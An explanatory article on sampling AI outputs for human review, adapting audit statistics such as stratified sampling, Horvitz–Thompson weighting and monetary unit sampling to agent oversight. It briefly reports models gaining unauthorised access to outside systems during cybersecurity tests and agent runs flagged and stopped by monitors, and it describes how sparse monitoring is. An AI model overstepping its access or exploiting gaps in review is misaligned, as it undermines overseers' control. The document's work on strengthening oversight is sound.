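# Risk-weighted and value-weighted sampling of AI outputs for human review

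## Why review is sampled, and what can be weighted

AI systems write code, send payments, answer customers and run commands on computers faster than people can check their work, so organisations review only part of it. Risk-weighted and value-weighted sampling are methods for choosing that part. Value weighting makes human review more likely for outputs in which an error would do more harm. Risk weighting also accounts for how likely an error is. Both ideas are older than AI. Financial auditors, customs officers and workplace inspectors have long faced more ledgers, containers and factories than they could examine.

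### More output than reviewers

At the companies that build the most advanced models, people read almost none of what the models do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calculates the share from the companies' disclosures. At Anthropic, automated monitors scan the transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) and flag about 100,000 a week, of which people read about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the agents must produce about 50 to 100 million a week on the company's most-used internal platform alone, and people read at most one in a million. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions went on to review.

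Hiring more reviewers will not close a gap that large. People at Anthropic would have to read at least 10,000 times as much as they do now to cover even 1% of its transcripts. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that large codebases already had too few reviewers before agents began proposing changes.

Requiring a person to approve every output does not help much either. Users who face constant approval requests stop paying close attention to what they approve, a pattern that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss as "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that once the volume of material persistently exceeds what reviewers can handle, review continues in name only. Its evidence includes peer review at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer science conferences, where about one in twenty papers accepted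 in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. The paper proposes capping the inflow at what reviewers can manage. A company could do that with its own agents, but it would give up much of the volume for which it deployed them.

Automated reviewers already take a first pass at the AI companies, but they miss things that people catch. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examines reviews of instruction files, the text files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Both people and AI tools had reviewed 446 of the proposed changes, and 139 of these contained instructions written by an AI. In 109 of the 139, the AI review missed at least one substantive concern that a person then raised. These were the AI reviewers that the projects happened to use, and a purpose-built one might do better. For now, human review remains useful and scarce, so someone has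 to decide which outputs people review.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranks a hiring system's decisions by the estimated bias in each. The top 5% of the ranking contained 55% of the candidates whom the system had harmed, about nine times the 6% found in a random 5%. The top 1% alone contained about half of the harmed candidates, and the next 4% added only about five percentage points. The other 45% were further down the ranking, where a reviewer with a small budget would never reach them.

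### One week of payments

An *item* is one unit of AI work that a person could review, such as a payment, a code change or a command. Its *stakes* are the harm that would follow if it were wrong. Its *risk* is the probability that it is wrong multiplied by its stakes. A 1% chance of losing $100,000 and a 50% chance of losing $2,000 are both a risk of $1,000, although the stakes differ fifty-fold.

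Suppose an AI agent makes 10,000 payments in a week, totaling $7.35 million, and staff have time to check 200.

| Payment | Number | Total | Share of items | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9,000 | $450,000 | 90% | 6% |
| $2,000 | 950 | $1,900,000 | 9.5% | 26% |
| $100,000 | 50 | $5,000,000 | 0.5% | 68% |

Each row could serve as a *stratum*, a group of items formed before sampling and given its own sampling rate.

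Two fractions describe how much the staff have reviewed. *Item coverage* is the number of items reviewed divided by the number produced. *Value coverage* is the summed stakes of the reviewed items divided by the summed stakes of all items. If staff check the 50 largest payments and 150 of the $2,000 ones, item coverage is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%, and value coverage is $5.3 million out of $7.35 million, or 72%. A plain random sample of 200 gives 2% item coverage and, on average, 2% value coverage. But its value coverage varies widely from week to week. In about 36% of weeks, the sample would include none of the $100,000 payments, and value coverage would be around 0.6%.

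The amount of a payment is a convenient proxy for its stakes because it is known before review, but it is an imperfect one. A firm may recover a mistaken $100,000 from an honest supplier, while a $50 payment to a company under sanctions could cost far more than $50. Most AI outputs, such as a code change or a paragraph of medical advice, have no recorded value, so someone must estimate the stakes before weighting can begin. That estimate can run into a problem that *Flow-by-Flow* describes for any filter that has to judge content: an AI judge introduces its own errors, and human judges use up the time the filter was meant to save.

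Reviewers may also miss errors in the outputs they examine. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard for auditors of US public companies, distinguishes this risk from sampling risk, which increases as the sample gets smaller. An auditor who examines every item may still fail to recognise a misstatement. How often reviewers of AI work miss errors is largely unmeasured. Pistillo and colleagues found published tests of the automated monitors but none of the people downstream of them. They suggest planting known flaws and counting how many get through, much as US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images.

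An item missing from the list that a sample is drawn from cannot be selected under any sampling plan, and it is also missing from the denominator of both coverage figures. In the standard's example, an auditor who confirms the receivables in a company's books will not discover the ones missing from the books. Anthropic had the same problem in 2026, when it searched for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents, but the search had overlooked a further set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company's wider sweep flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

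### Thresholds, random samples and unequal chances

The simplest way to choose is to review everything above a threshold and nothing below it. With a threshold of $10,000, staff would check all 50 large payments, reach a value coverage of 68% and have 150 checks left. The threshold can also be based on a model's stated confidence or on how suspicious a transcript looks to a monitor. This method cannot find any errors below the threshold, however many there are.

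In a plain random sample, every payment has the same chance of review, here 2%. Nobody has to guess where the errors are, and the sample resembles the week's payments as a whole, with about 180 small payments, 19 of the $2,000 ones and one large one.

Staff can also draw a sample with unequal chances, for example by taking all 50 large payments, 100 of the $2,000 payments and 50 of the small ones. The chance that a given payment enters the sample, its *inclusion probability*, is then 100% for a large payment, 10.5% for a $2,000 payment and 0.56% for a small one. Value coverage is 71%, one point lower than under the plan without small payments, but the sample includes payments from every group. Because each small payment in the sample represents 180 in the population, an error in it has to count 180 times in any estimate of the total.

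Real schemes mix these methods. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that reviews every AI decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and spot-checks the rest at random with a small probability. The goal is to keep the share of errors that escape review close to a chosen target while reviewing as little as possible. Errors are discovered only when someone reviews the item, so the scheme divides each error found by the item's inclusion probability and adjusts the threshold accordingly.

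If the target is for 10% of errors to go unreviewed and the spot-check rate is 5%, an error found in a spot check stands for 20 errors. It raises the threshold by 17 steps, which sends more decisions to review. An error found below the threshold, where review was certain, lowers it by a tenth of a step. Over time, these adjustments balance when one error in ten goes unreviewed. This holds even if the confidence scores are poor, although poor scores mean more reviewing. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, because its margin shrinks only as errors accumulate.

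This rule uses the confidence score to direct review toward items that are likely to be wrong. It does not account for the stakes, so a wrong $50 payment and a wrong $100,000 payment count the same.

### Catching errors and measuring them

People review AI work to catch errors before they do harm, and to measure how common errors are so they can decide whether to trust the system with more or less work. A sample that serves one purpose well may be nearly useless for the other.

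Suppose that 2% of the payments in each group are wrong: 180 small ones, 19 of the $2,000 ones and one large one, worth $147,000 together. Checking the 50 largest payments and 150 from the middle group catches four errors on average, the same number as checking 200 payments at random. But the errors caught are worth an average total of $106,000 with the first method and $2,940 with the random sample. When error rates are equal in every group, value coverage is also the share of the money in wrong payments that review can catch. If the rates differ, the better guide is *risk coverage*, which weights each item by its risk instead of its stakes.

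The plan that favours large payments fails as a measurement. It includes no $50 payments, so if the agent got 10% of those wrong, staff would see none of the 900 errors. A random sample of 200 payments would include about 18 of them. The random sample is still imprecise, because four errors in 200 are compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 5%. It is even less precise about the amount of money lost, because each one sampled represents 50 payments, so one wrong $100,000 payment would produce an estimated loss of $5 million.

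*Governance by Evidence* (2025) includes a human review done purely for measurement. In this study of legally regulated data in decision-tree models, an AI pipeline labelled 19,405 publications. A human reviewer checked 1,000 of them without seeing the AI's labels. The sample matched the mix of sources in the whole set and was large enough to estimate a percentage to within about three points. The audit produced a deliberately conservative multiplier of about 0.415 for one of the pipeline's main counts, so every 100 cases the AI had counted became 41 or 42. Reviewing only the most suspicious records could not have produced this multiplier. The audit did not correct the individual labels on the other 18,405 publications.

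Review meant to catch problems must also happen quickly, whereas review meant for measurement can wait. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began looking at it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. At Anthropic's usual pace of 50 transcripts a week, reviewers would need nearly two years to work through an incident that set off 5,000 flags at once.

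The sample also depends on what one wants to measure. Jarmak gives the example of a workload in which 2% of the items are defective. A sample of 100 in natural proportions contains two defects, so missing one cuts a checker's detection rate from 100% to 50%. A sample of 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective items gives a much steadier detection rate. However, this sample no longer resembles the workload, so any estimate for the whole workload needs reweighting.

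An organisation can divide a single review budget between targeted and random selection. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes audits in which researchers at AI companies explain to an independent auditor the work that they and their AI systems have produced. Auditors could pick work because it is important, novel or shows signs that no person reviewed it properly, and would ideally choose a portion by random or stratified sampling to track trends.

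Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many random audits it takes to discover that a problem exists, which is fewer than it takes to measure one. If a share *p* of the work would fail, and failures are independent, then *n* audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits at a failure rate of 25% and 90 audits at 5%. For lower rates, they look to risk cues for early detection. The single wrong $100,000 payment in the example is one item in 10,000, so a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including it.

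## Stratified sampling and unequal chances of selection

In stratified sampling, reviewers sort every item into exactly one group, or stratum, using something they know in advance, such as the amount of a payment. They choose how many items to check in each stratum, draw that many at random, and estimate the errors in that stratum. They then add up these estimates to estimate the total for all items. A stratum of 9,000 payments counts as 9,000 payments in that total, however few of them reviewers have checked.

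Jerzy Neyman (1934) set out the theory by comparing stratified sampling with "purposive selection", in which researchers picked districts so that the sample's averages matched those of the whole country. The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had used 29 of Italy's 214 districts to estimate population growth and found the results unsatisfactory. Neyman showed that such estimates generally rely on a straight-line relationship between the quantity of interest and the matched averages. His plot of income against birth rate across the Italian districts was far from a straight line. Random draws within strata don't need this assumption, provided the sample includes something from every stratum. A manager who hand-picks typical-looking AI outputs for review faces the same problem as Gini and Galvani.

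### Dividing the checks between strata

*Proportional allocation* samples every stratum at the same rate, which is 2% in the payment example with 200 checks. The sample then has the same mix of strata as the full set of payments, which a plain random sample matches only on average.

Neyman also derived the division that makes the estimated total as precise as possible. Under *Neyman allocation*, the number of checks in stratum *h* is

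*n<sub>h</sub>* = *n* × *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>* / Σ *N<sub>i</sub>S<sub>i</sub>*

where *n* is the total number of checks, *N<sub>h</sub>* is the number of items in the stratum and *S<sub>h</sub>* is the standard deviation of the error amount, which measures how much that amount varies from item to item. If every item in a stratum had the same error, one check would reveal it, however large the stratum. The more the errors vary, the more checks the stratum needs.

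Suppose each payment has a 2% chance of being entirely wrong, so its error is either zero or the full amount. The standard deviation of the error is then √(0.02 × 0.98) times the payment, or about 0.14 times the payment.

| Payment | Number | Standard deviation of error | Proportional | Neyman formula | Neyman with all large payments taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9,000 | $7 | 180 | 12 | 29 |
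| $2,000 | 950 | $280 | 19 | 52 | 121 |
| $100,000 | 50 | $14,000 | 1 | 136 | 50 |

The formula assigns 136 checks to large payments, but only 50 large payments exist. In the US Census Bureau report *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, Wright (2016) points out this flaw and avoids it by assigning checks one at a time. Each check goes to the stratum where it reduces the variance of the estimate most, within limits set for each stratum. In the example, all 50 large payments enter the sample, because even the fiftieth reduces the variance about 40 times as much as the last check on a $2,000 payment. The other 150 checks go to 29 small payments and 121 middle ones.

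Including all 50 large payments in the sample cuts the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) from about $703,000 under proportional allocation to about $25,000. Proportional allocation does no better here than a plain random sample. The wrong payments are worth $147,000 in total, but in 49 weeks out of 50 the proportional sample misses the one wrong $100,000 payment, and the estimate averages $47,000. In the remaining week, it jumps to about $5 million. Staff also could not calculate the precision of a proportional sample, because an unbiased estimate of the variance requires at least two items from each stratum, as Wright notes.

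The exact split matters much less than including the large payments. The earlier plan of 50 large, 100 middle and 50 small payments gives a standard error of about $27,000.

Some items also take longer to review than others. *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, a manual for the statistical software SAS, makes the number of checks in a stratum proportional to *N<sub>h</sub>S<sub>h</sub>*/√*C<sub>h</sub>*, where *C<sub>h</sub>* is the cost of one review, measured here in staff time. Suppose a small payment takes five minutes to check and a middle one takes twenty. For the same total staff time, the best split changes from 29 small and 121 middle payments to about 54 and 115, which lowers the standard error by only about 3%.

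All of this depends on staff knowing how much the errors vary, which they cannot know before they have reviewed anything. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which tests ways of dividing human audits of AI outputs, therefore treats Neyman allocation as an ideal that nobody can apply directly. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can do worse than proportional sampling, which he recommended when researchers do not know in advance what they will measure. A small pilot sample may not solve the problem, because its noise can make the estimated allocation less efficient than a balanced one, according to a result by Cai and Rafi cited in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026).

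Unequal sampling rates help so much in the payment example because the amounts are known and differ 2,000-fold. They help much less if reviewers only want to know how often an AI system is wrong. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is 0.14 at an error rate of 2% and 0.5 at 50%, a ratio of less than four. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) reports similarly modest savings. Using different sampling rates reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9% when an AI judge predicted human ratings well in one stratum and poorly in another.

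### Weighting the findings

With all the large payments in the sample, the inclusion probability is 100% for a large payment, 12.7% for a middle one and 0.32% for a small one. An estimate of the total has to undo these differences. The standard method is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which Horvitz and Thompson (1952) introduced in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. It divides each finding by the item's inclusion probability and adds up the results:

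estimated total = Σ *y<sub>k</sub>*/*π<sub>k</sub>*

Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is the error amount in sampled item *k*, and *π<sub>k</sub>* is the probability that the item is included in the sample. A small payment has a 1 in 310 chance of entering the sample and counts 310 times when it does, so over many samples it counts once on average. Every other item also counts once on average, so the estimate is right on average whatever the pattern of errors.

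Suppose staff find one wrong large payment, three wrong middle ones and one wrong small one. The estimated loss is $100,000 + (3 × $2,000)/0.127 + $50/0.0032, or about $163,000, reasonably close to the true loss of $147,000.

The raw error rate in such a sample can be far from the true rate. Small payments make up 90% of the items, so if 10% of them are wrong and 2% of the others are, the agent's true error rate is 9.2%. But small payments make up less than 15% of the sample, so staff would find about six errors in 200 checks, a raw rate of 3.2%. A team that switched from plain random sampling to this plan would see its error rate drop by about two-thirds with no change in the agent. The raw rate can also be too high. If five of the 50 large payments are wrong and 2% of the rest are, the raw rate is 4% and the true rate is 2%. Medical researchers have long had the same problem with screening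 tests, because doctors verify mainly the patients who screened positive. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the correction for this "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

Weighting removes the bias, but a plan that estimates money efficiently can still be poor for counting mistakes. The five errors above give an estimate of 335 wrong payments, when the true number is 200, because the single wrong $50 payment counts as 310. Very small inclusion probabilities make this worse, since one rare finding can dominate the estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) addresses the same problem in automated tests of language models. It concentrates the tests on inputs where failures are likely, but mixes in ordinary random sampling to limit how large any weight can get.

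Aronow and Samii show in *Variance estimation for the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* that an unbiased estimate of the total requires every item's inclusion probability to be known and above zero. A plan that skips the $50 payments fails this condition, and no weighting can correct for the omission. The errors in those payments could total anything up to $450,000. Choosing items by hunch also fails the condition, because nobody knows what chance each item had of being selected.

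*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) applies these rules to AI output. Three language models classify administrative texts as research or not research, and people check a sample. The six strata are based on the models' labels, ranging from three "research" labels to three "not research" labels. Within each stratum, a text's chance of selection rises with the amount of money attached to it, and people read the texts for all 71 of the largest research grants and commitments. Every text has a known inclusion probability, but it is zero for 391 texts without a positive sampling size. Excluding these texts does not affect an estimate in dollars if they carry no money, but a count of texts would miss them.

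### Correcting an AI judge with random human checks

Many organisations use a second AI system to judge whether an agent has succeeded, then correct for the judge's error rates, measured once on a hand-labelled sample. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, accepted for a conference in February 2027) shows why this can fail. A judge's error rates depend on the work it reads, which differs between agents. In an earlier analysis cited in the paper, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful episodes among the shortest third but only 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps would therefore look worse than it is. In a simulated comparison of four agents, the one-time correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts.

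Their remedy is to have people label a random sample of each agent's own episodes. A statistical model uses the judge's verdict and the features of each episode to predict the probability that the agent succeeded. For each episode in the human sample, the method subtracts the prediction from the human label and divides the result by the inclusion probability. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applied to the prediction errors. Suppose the predictions for 1,000 episodes add up to 700 successes, and in a 12% sample the human labels add up to 12 fewer successes than predicted. Dividing 12 by 0.12 gives 100, so the corrected estimate is 600 successes. The estimate is right on average even if the prediction model is poor, but a good model makes it more precise.

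In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with 48 types of episode, a correction based on 600 separately collected calibration labels missed the true success rate by 18.8 percentage points on average, and one based on 4,800 labels missed it by 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the agent's own episodes reduced the error to about two points. They do not report how many episodes the 12% came from, so the comparison does not show which method takes less human work. If there were 40,000 episodes, 12% would be 4,800 labels. The data are partly synthetic, and the method treats human labels as correct.

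Labeling 12% of transcripts would be impossible at the scale of the AI companies, since 12% of 50 million a week is six million. But the precision of an estimated success rate depends mainly on the number of labels, not on their share of the total, so a much smaller percentage could be enough.

Ameur and colleagues also test whether it helps to distribute the labels by Neyman allocation. Their rule samples more heavily where the outcome is more uncertain, with a minimum rate everywhere and a maximum of 100%. Because the uncertainty is unknown at first, they estimate it from a random pilot. A uniform audit had 7.7% higher variance than the ideal allocation. With 20,000 episodes, the pilot-based rule's variance was 7.6% above the ideal, so errors in estimating the uncertainty cancelled nearly all the gain. With 500,000 episodes, the gap shrank to 1.8%. Most of the improvement over the one-time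 correction came from having a random audit at all.

### Audits that can stop at any time

Reviewers usually check the results after each batch and stop when the answer seems clear. This makes ordinary statistical methods unreliable, because every look is another chance for a random fluctuation to seem decisive. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 episodes each, computing a new 95% confidence interval after every episode. Only 53.5% of the audits had intervals that all contained the true success rate.

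An *anytime-valid* method keeps its error guarantee no matter when the reviewer stops. One such method uses imaginary bets. The reviewer starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis, such as "this agent succeeds 80% of the time", at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 5%, no matter how long the betting continues. If it does, the reviewer can reject the hypothesis and stop. Ameur and colleagues test every possible success rate this way, and the rates not yet rejected form their interval. In 99.5% of the simulated audits, the intervals contained the true success rate throughout, but they had to be wider to do so. The guarantee covers one fixed version of an agent working on independently drawn tasks, so it no longer holds if the agent is updated.

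Small inclusion probabilities are also a problem here, because an item that reviewers seldom label carries a large weight. One bad result could wipe out the imaginary winnings, so the reviewer has to bet cautiously. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can therefore be a poor choice when the aim is to reach a decision rather than to estimate an average, because it can assign few labels to the prompts that most limit how much the reviewer can bet.

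Sequential tests can also vary who checks each item. The procedure by Ham and colleagues selects an AI score, a human review, or an AI score followed by a human review for each item, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. In numerical experiments that varied the price of human review, the procedure cost up to 36% less than using only people or only AI, whichever was cheaper. The savings were largest at intermediate prices. When human review was very cheap or very expensive, a single source did about as well.

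*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that inclusion probabilities be known. The auditor may choose inputs wherever problems seem likely and adjust the search after every result. This cannot estimate the average error rate, but it can test whether the system has a *failure mode*, meaning a sufficiently large group of inputs on which accuracy falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 83% and the auditor bets that accuracy in a suspect group is only 63%. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's money by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row would turn $1 into more than $20, which is enough to establish a failure mode.

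Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues run a second bet against the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode. They prove that no valid test can settle that claim with useful power until the auditor has completed a preset number of checks. Even then, a pass shows that the system is sound only if the auditor is good at finding problems. In the paper's simulations, less capable auditors often passed systems that had a failure mode, while an auditor who knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 checks.

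They also audited an AI pipeline that extracts social information, such as housing problems and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor, a program, was not given the categories but still learned to sample those with low agreement most often. Whether people would search as well is untested.

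The experiments counted a group as a possible failure mode only if it made up at least 5% of the inputs. In the payment example, the $100,000 payments are 0.5% of the items, so an agent could get all of them wrong and still pass. An auditor could avoid this by measuring a group's size in dollars, since those payments make up 68% of the money.

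## Monetary unit sampling in financial auditing

In monetary unit sampling, auditors treat an account as a list of individual dollars, select some of them, and check the whole payment that each one belongs to. A $2,000 payment is therefore 40 times as likely to be selected as a $50 payment. Lakis and Masiulevičius (2017), in *Limitations and Application Possibilities of the Monetory Unit Audit Sampling Method*, call monetary unit sampling the most widely used method of statistical sampling in auditing. But many auditors still choose samples by judgement. In surveys from 2007, only 5.3% of Lithuanian auditors used statistical sampling of any kind.

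### Accounts with few errors

In the late 1950s, Kenneth Stringer began to study whether his accounting firm, Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, could use statistical sampling in its audits. Sampling was difficult to use because most items in an account are correct. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field from the late 1980s, gives error rates for 55 sets of accounts receivable (money that customers owe a company). Researchers had picked these sets because they contained many errors, yet the median error rate was only 2.4%. A quarter of the sets had error rates of 0.4% or less. At a rate of 0.4%, two out of three samples of 100 items would contain no errors.

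The usual way to set confidence limits on an estimate is to assume that the results of repeated samples would follow a normal curve, and to estimate the curve's width from the variation within the sample. When a sample contains no errors, there is no variation, so the estimated width is zero. Taken literally, this would mean that the whole account is certainly free of error.

An auditor could instead average the correct amounts in the sample and scale the average up to the whole account, but the estimate would then depend on which items were sampled. In the example of 10,000 payments worth $7.35 million, a random sample of 200 payments without errors would give an estimated total of about $2.45 million if it included none of the $100,000 payments, $7.35 million if it included one and $12.25 million if it included two. Stringer objected that every sample without errors should lead the auditor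 to the same conclusion.

Limits based on the normal curve are still unreliable when the sample contains a few errors. The survey reproduces simulations by Frost and Tamura in which 1% of the items in an account were overstated and the auditor checked 100. The upper limit should have been below the true error in 2.5% of samples, but it was too low in 48.5% of them. With 800 checks, it was still too low in 14.4%. A sample that happens to contain few errors gives a low estimate and shows little variation, so the upper limit is closest to the estimate when the estimate is furthest below the true error. A limit that is too low is dangerous for auditors because they can be sued for approving inflated accounts.

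Stringer worked out a solution with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University and presented it to the American Statistical Association in 1963. The method did not rely on the normal distribution, and it gave a sensible limit on the total error even when the sample contained no errors. Van Heerden had devised a similar procedure by 1961, but American accountants were slow to hear of it. A 1973 article by Anderson and Teitlebaum explained "dollar-unit sampling" to a wider audience.

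Monetary unit sampling needs both its method of drawing the sample and its method of calculating the error limit. In the 1970s, Neter and Loebbecke tested several estimators on populations built from real audit data. Sampling individual dollars but calculating the limit from the normal distribution generally performed poorly.

### From a tolerable error to a sample

The auditor first sets the *tolerable misstatement*, which is how much error the account could contain before it would matter. Suppose the staff who check the AI agent's payments set it at $220,500, or 3% of the week's total. They also accept a 5% risk of approving a week that contains that much error, so they want 95% confidence.

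The accepted risk determines the *confidence factor*, which Lakis and Masiulevičius call the reliability factor. If 3% of the dollars are wrong, the chance that 100 randomly drawn dollars are all good is 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or just under 5%. More generally, if a share *p* of the dollars is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly drawn dollars are all good is about *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. This chance is 5% when *n* × *p* is 3.0, so the factor for a 5% risk is 3.0. Lakis and Masiulevičius give a factor of 4.61 for a 1% risk and 0.7 for a 50% risk.

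The *sampling interval* is the tolerable misstatement divided by the factor, here $220,500 / 3.0 = $73,500. The $7.35 million contains 100 such intervals, so the sample has 100 selection points.

Staff then list the payments and keep a running total. They pick a random starting point between $1 and $73,500 and move forward $73,500 at a time to the end of the list, selecting the payment that contains the dollar at each point. Suppose the starting point is dollar 28,000, and the list begins with a $100,000 payment followed by a $2,000 one. The first point falls within the $100,000 payment, and the second, dollar 101,500, falls within the $2,000 payment. Auditors call this method systematic selection. It requires only one random number, but a repeating pattern in the list can distort the sample, so staff should check the order of the list first.

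| Payment | Number | Total | Chance of selection | Average number selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 9,000 | $450,000 | 0.07% | 6 |
| $2,000 | 950 | $1,900,000 | 2.7% | 26 |
| $100,000 | 50 | $5,000,000 | 100% | 50 |

The sampling points are $73,500 apart, so each of the 50 payments of $100,000 contains at least one point and is certain to enter the sample. Some contain two, and together the 50 payments contain 68 of the 100 points. The other 32 points fall on about 26 middle payments and 6 small ones. Staff therefore check about 82 payments, for an item coverage of 0.8% and a value coverage of 69%.

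If these staff use their 200 checks to cover all 50 large payments and spread the other 150 over the remaining $2.35 million, the interval shrinks to about $15,700. Those 150 checks cover about 121 middle payments and 29 small ones. Neyman allocation gives the same split because the Neyman calculation assumed that errors vary in proportion to the size of the payment.

### From the errors found to an upper limit

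If all 82 payments are correct, staff can be 95% confident that the week's misstatement is no more than three intervals, or $220,500. The factor of 3.0 is a slightly cautious shortcut. *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing* (Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, 2020) gives the exact formula for a sample with no errors, which puts the limit at about $216,900. With 200 error-free checks and the shorter interval, the limit would be $47,000.

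Suppose the agent paid $2,000 when it owed $1,000. The *taint* of a payment is the share of its recorded value that is wrong, here 50%. The selected dollar represents the $73,500 in its interval, so the *projected misstatement* is half of that, $36,750. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides the $1,000 error by the payment's 2.72% chance of selection, gives the same figure.

The upper limit has to allow for the possibility that the sample was lucky. Auditors usually calculate it with the *Stringer bound*, which starts from the limit for a clean sample and adds an amount for each error. With one completely wrong payment in the sample, the factor for 95% confidence would rise from 3.0 to 4.75, an increase of 1.75. This payment is only half wrong, so the bound adds half the increase:

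upper limit = (3.0 × $73,500) + (0.5 × 1.75 × $73,500) ≈ $284,800

This is above the tolerable $220,500, so the account fails. If there are several errors, the auditor ranks them from largest to smallest taint and multiplies each by the next increase in the factor. The second increase is about 1.55, so a second payment with a taint of 10% would add $11,400.

Staff have checked all 50 of the $100,000 payments, so they add the actual amount of any error in them to the limit without projecting it.

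An account can fail even if its total error is tolerable. The best estimate here is $36,750, but the sample cannot rule out an error of more than $220,500. The auditor might then take a larger sample, ask the company to correct its books, or check every item. In the earlier scenario where 2% of the payments in each group are wrong, the true loss is $147,000, which is tolerable. But staff would certainly find the one wrong $100,000 payment, and the upper limit would be at least $320,500. Recovering that money would lower the limit by $100,000.

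The account fails so easily because staff planned for no errors. Auditors who expect some misstatement multiply it by an "expansion factor" and subtract the result from the tolerable misstatement before they calculate the sample size. If staff expected $50,000 of misstatement and used an expansion factor of 1.6, they would need 157 selection points instead of 100. The interval would be about $46,800, and the sample would contain about 100 different payments, only 18 more than before. The same half-wrong payment would then give an upper limit of about $181,400, and the account would pass. Expected misstatement is hard to estimate, though. Lakis and Masiulevičius warn that guessing too low leaves the auditor with too little evidence and that guessing too high creates unnecessary work.

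### Errors that leave no large number in the books

Monetary unit sampling is designed to find overstated amounts. It is less likely to select an understated item because the chance of selection depends on the recorded amount. If the agent pays $50 on a $100,000 invoice, the payment has a 1 in 1,470 chance of selection, whereas a payment of the correct amount would have been certain to be selected.

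Monetary unit sampling suits some accounts better than others. According to *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, errors in receivables mostly overstate the amount, which suits the method. Errors in inventory overstate and understate it about equally often, and those in purchases and accounts payable (money the company owes) tend to understate it. Lakis and Masiulevičius say that auditors do not use the method for liabilities, where the main danger is that items are missing. Auditors cannot easily establish that a list is complete, so they question management and look for implausible totals.

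Items recorded at zero have no chance of selection, and negative items, such as refunds, reduce the running total used for selection. Auditors usually take both out and test them separately. *Sample sizes for a Monetary Unit Sample in an audit*, in the PracTools software manual, offers a choice of sampling only the positive amounts, only the negative ones, or all amounts with the minus signs removed. With the third option, a $100,000 refund has the same chance of selection as a $100,000 payment.

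The Stringer bound is also usually too cautious. In simulations, it was at least as reliable as auditors intended, but often far above the true error. Berger and colleagues cite a 1996 proof by Pap and van Zuijlen that it remains too cautious even as samples become very large. Auditors may therefore reject acceptable accounts, and clients pay for the extra work. Although the bound is common, the late-1980s survey found no satisfactory explanation of Stringer's formula in the auditing literature, not even an intuitive one.

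Statisticians have proposed many tighter limits. Fienberg, Neter and Leitch published one in 1977 that sorts each sampled dollar into one of 101 classes, from 0 to 100 cents wrong, and finds the largest total error compatible with the sample. It was considerably tighter than the Stringer bound, but in early tests on a large IBM computer, they calculated it only for samples with up to seven errors. Berger and colleagues propose a limit that adapts to the pattern of errors in the sample and was usually lower than Stringer's in their simulations. However, they cannot calculate it when the sample contains no errors, which is the case that led Stringer to develop a new method.

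Choosing a different statistical test may not make up for a small sample. Duke, Neter and Leitch (1982) compared eight tests on four accounting populations and concluded that audit decisions based on 100 observations tend to carry high sampling risks, according to the *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing*.

### Letting AI predictions guide an audit

An accounting firm may use an AI system to predict from receipts and contracts which transactions are misstated, but nobody knows in advance how accurate the predictions will be for a new client or year. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) look for ways to use such predictions to reduce human work without having to trust them. PricewaterhouseCoopers, one of the largest accounting firms, funded the research.

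A *risk-limiting financial audit* takes its name from a method of checking election results. The auditor draws one transaction at a time, checks it, and updates an interval for the share of the money that is misstated. The audit stops when the interval is narrow enough. The interval's limits are anytime-valid and come from the kind of betting described in the previous section.

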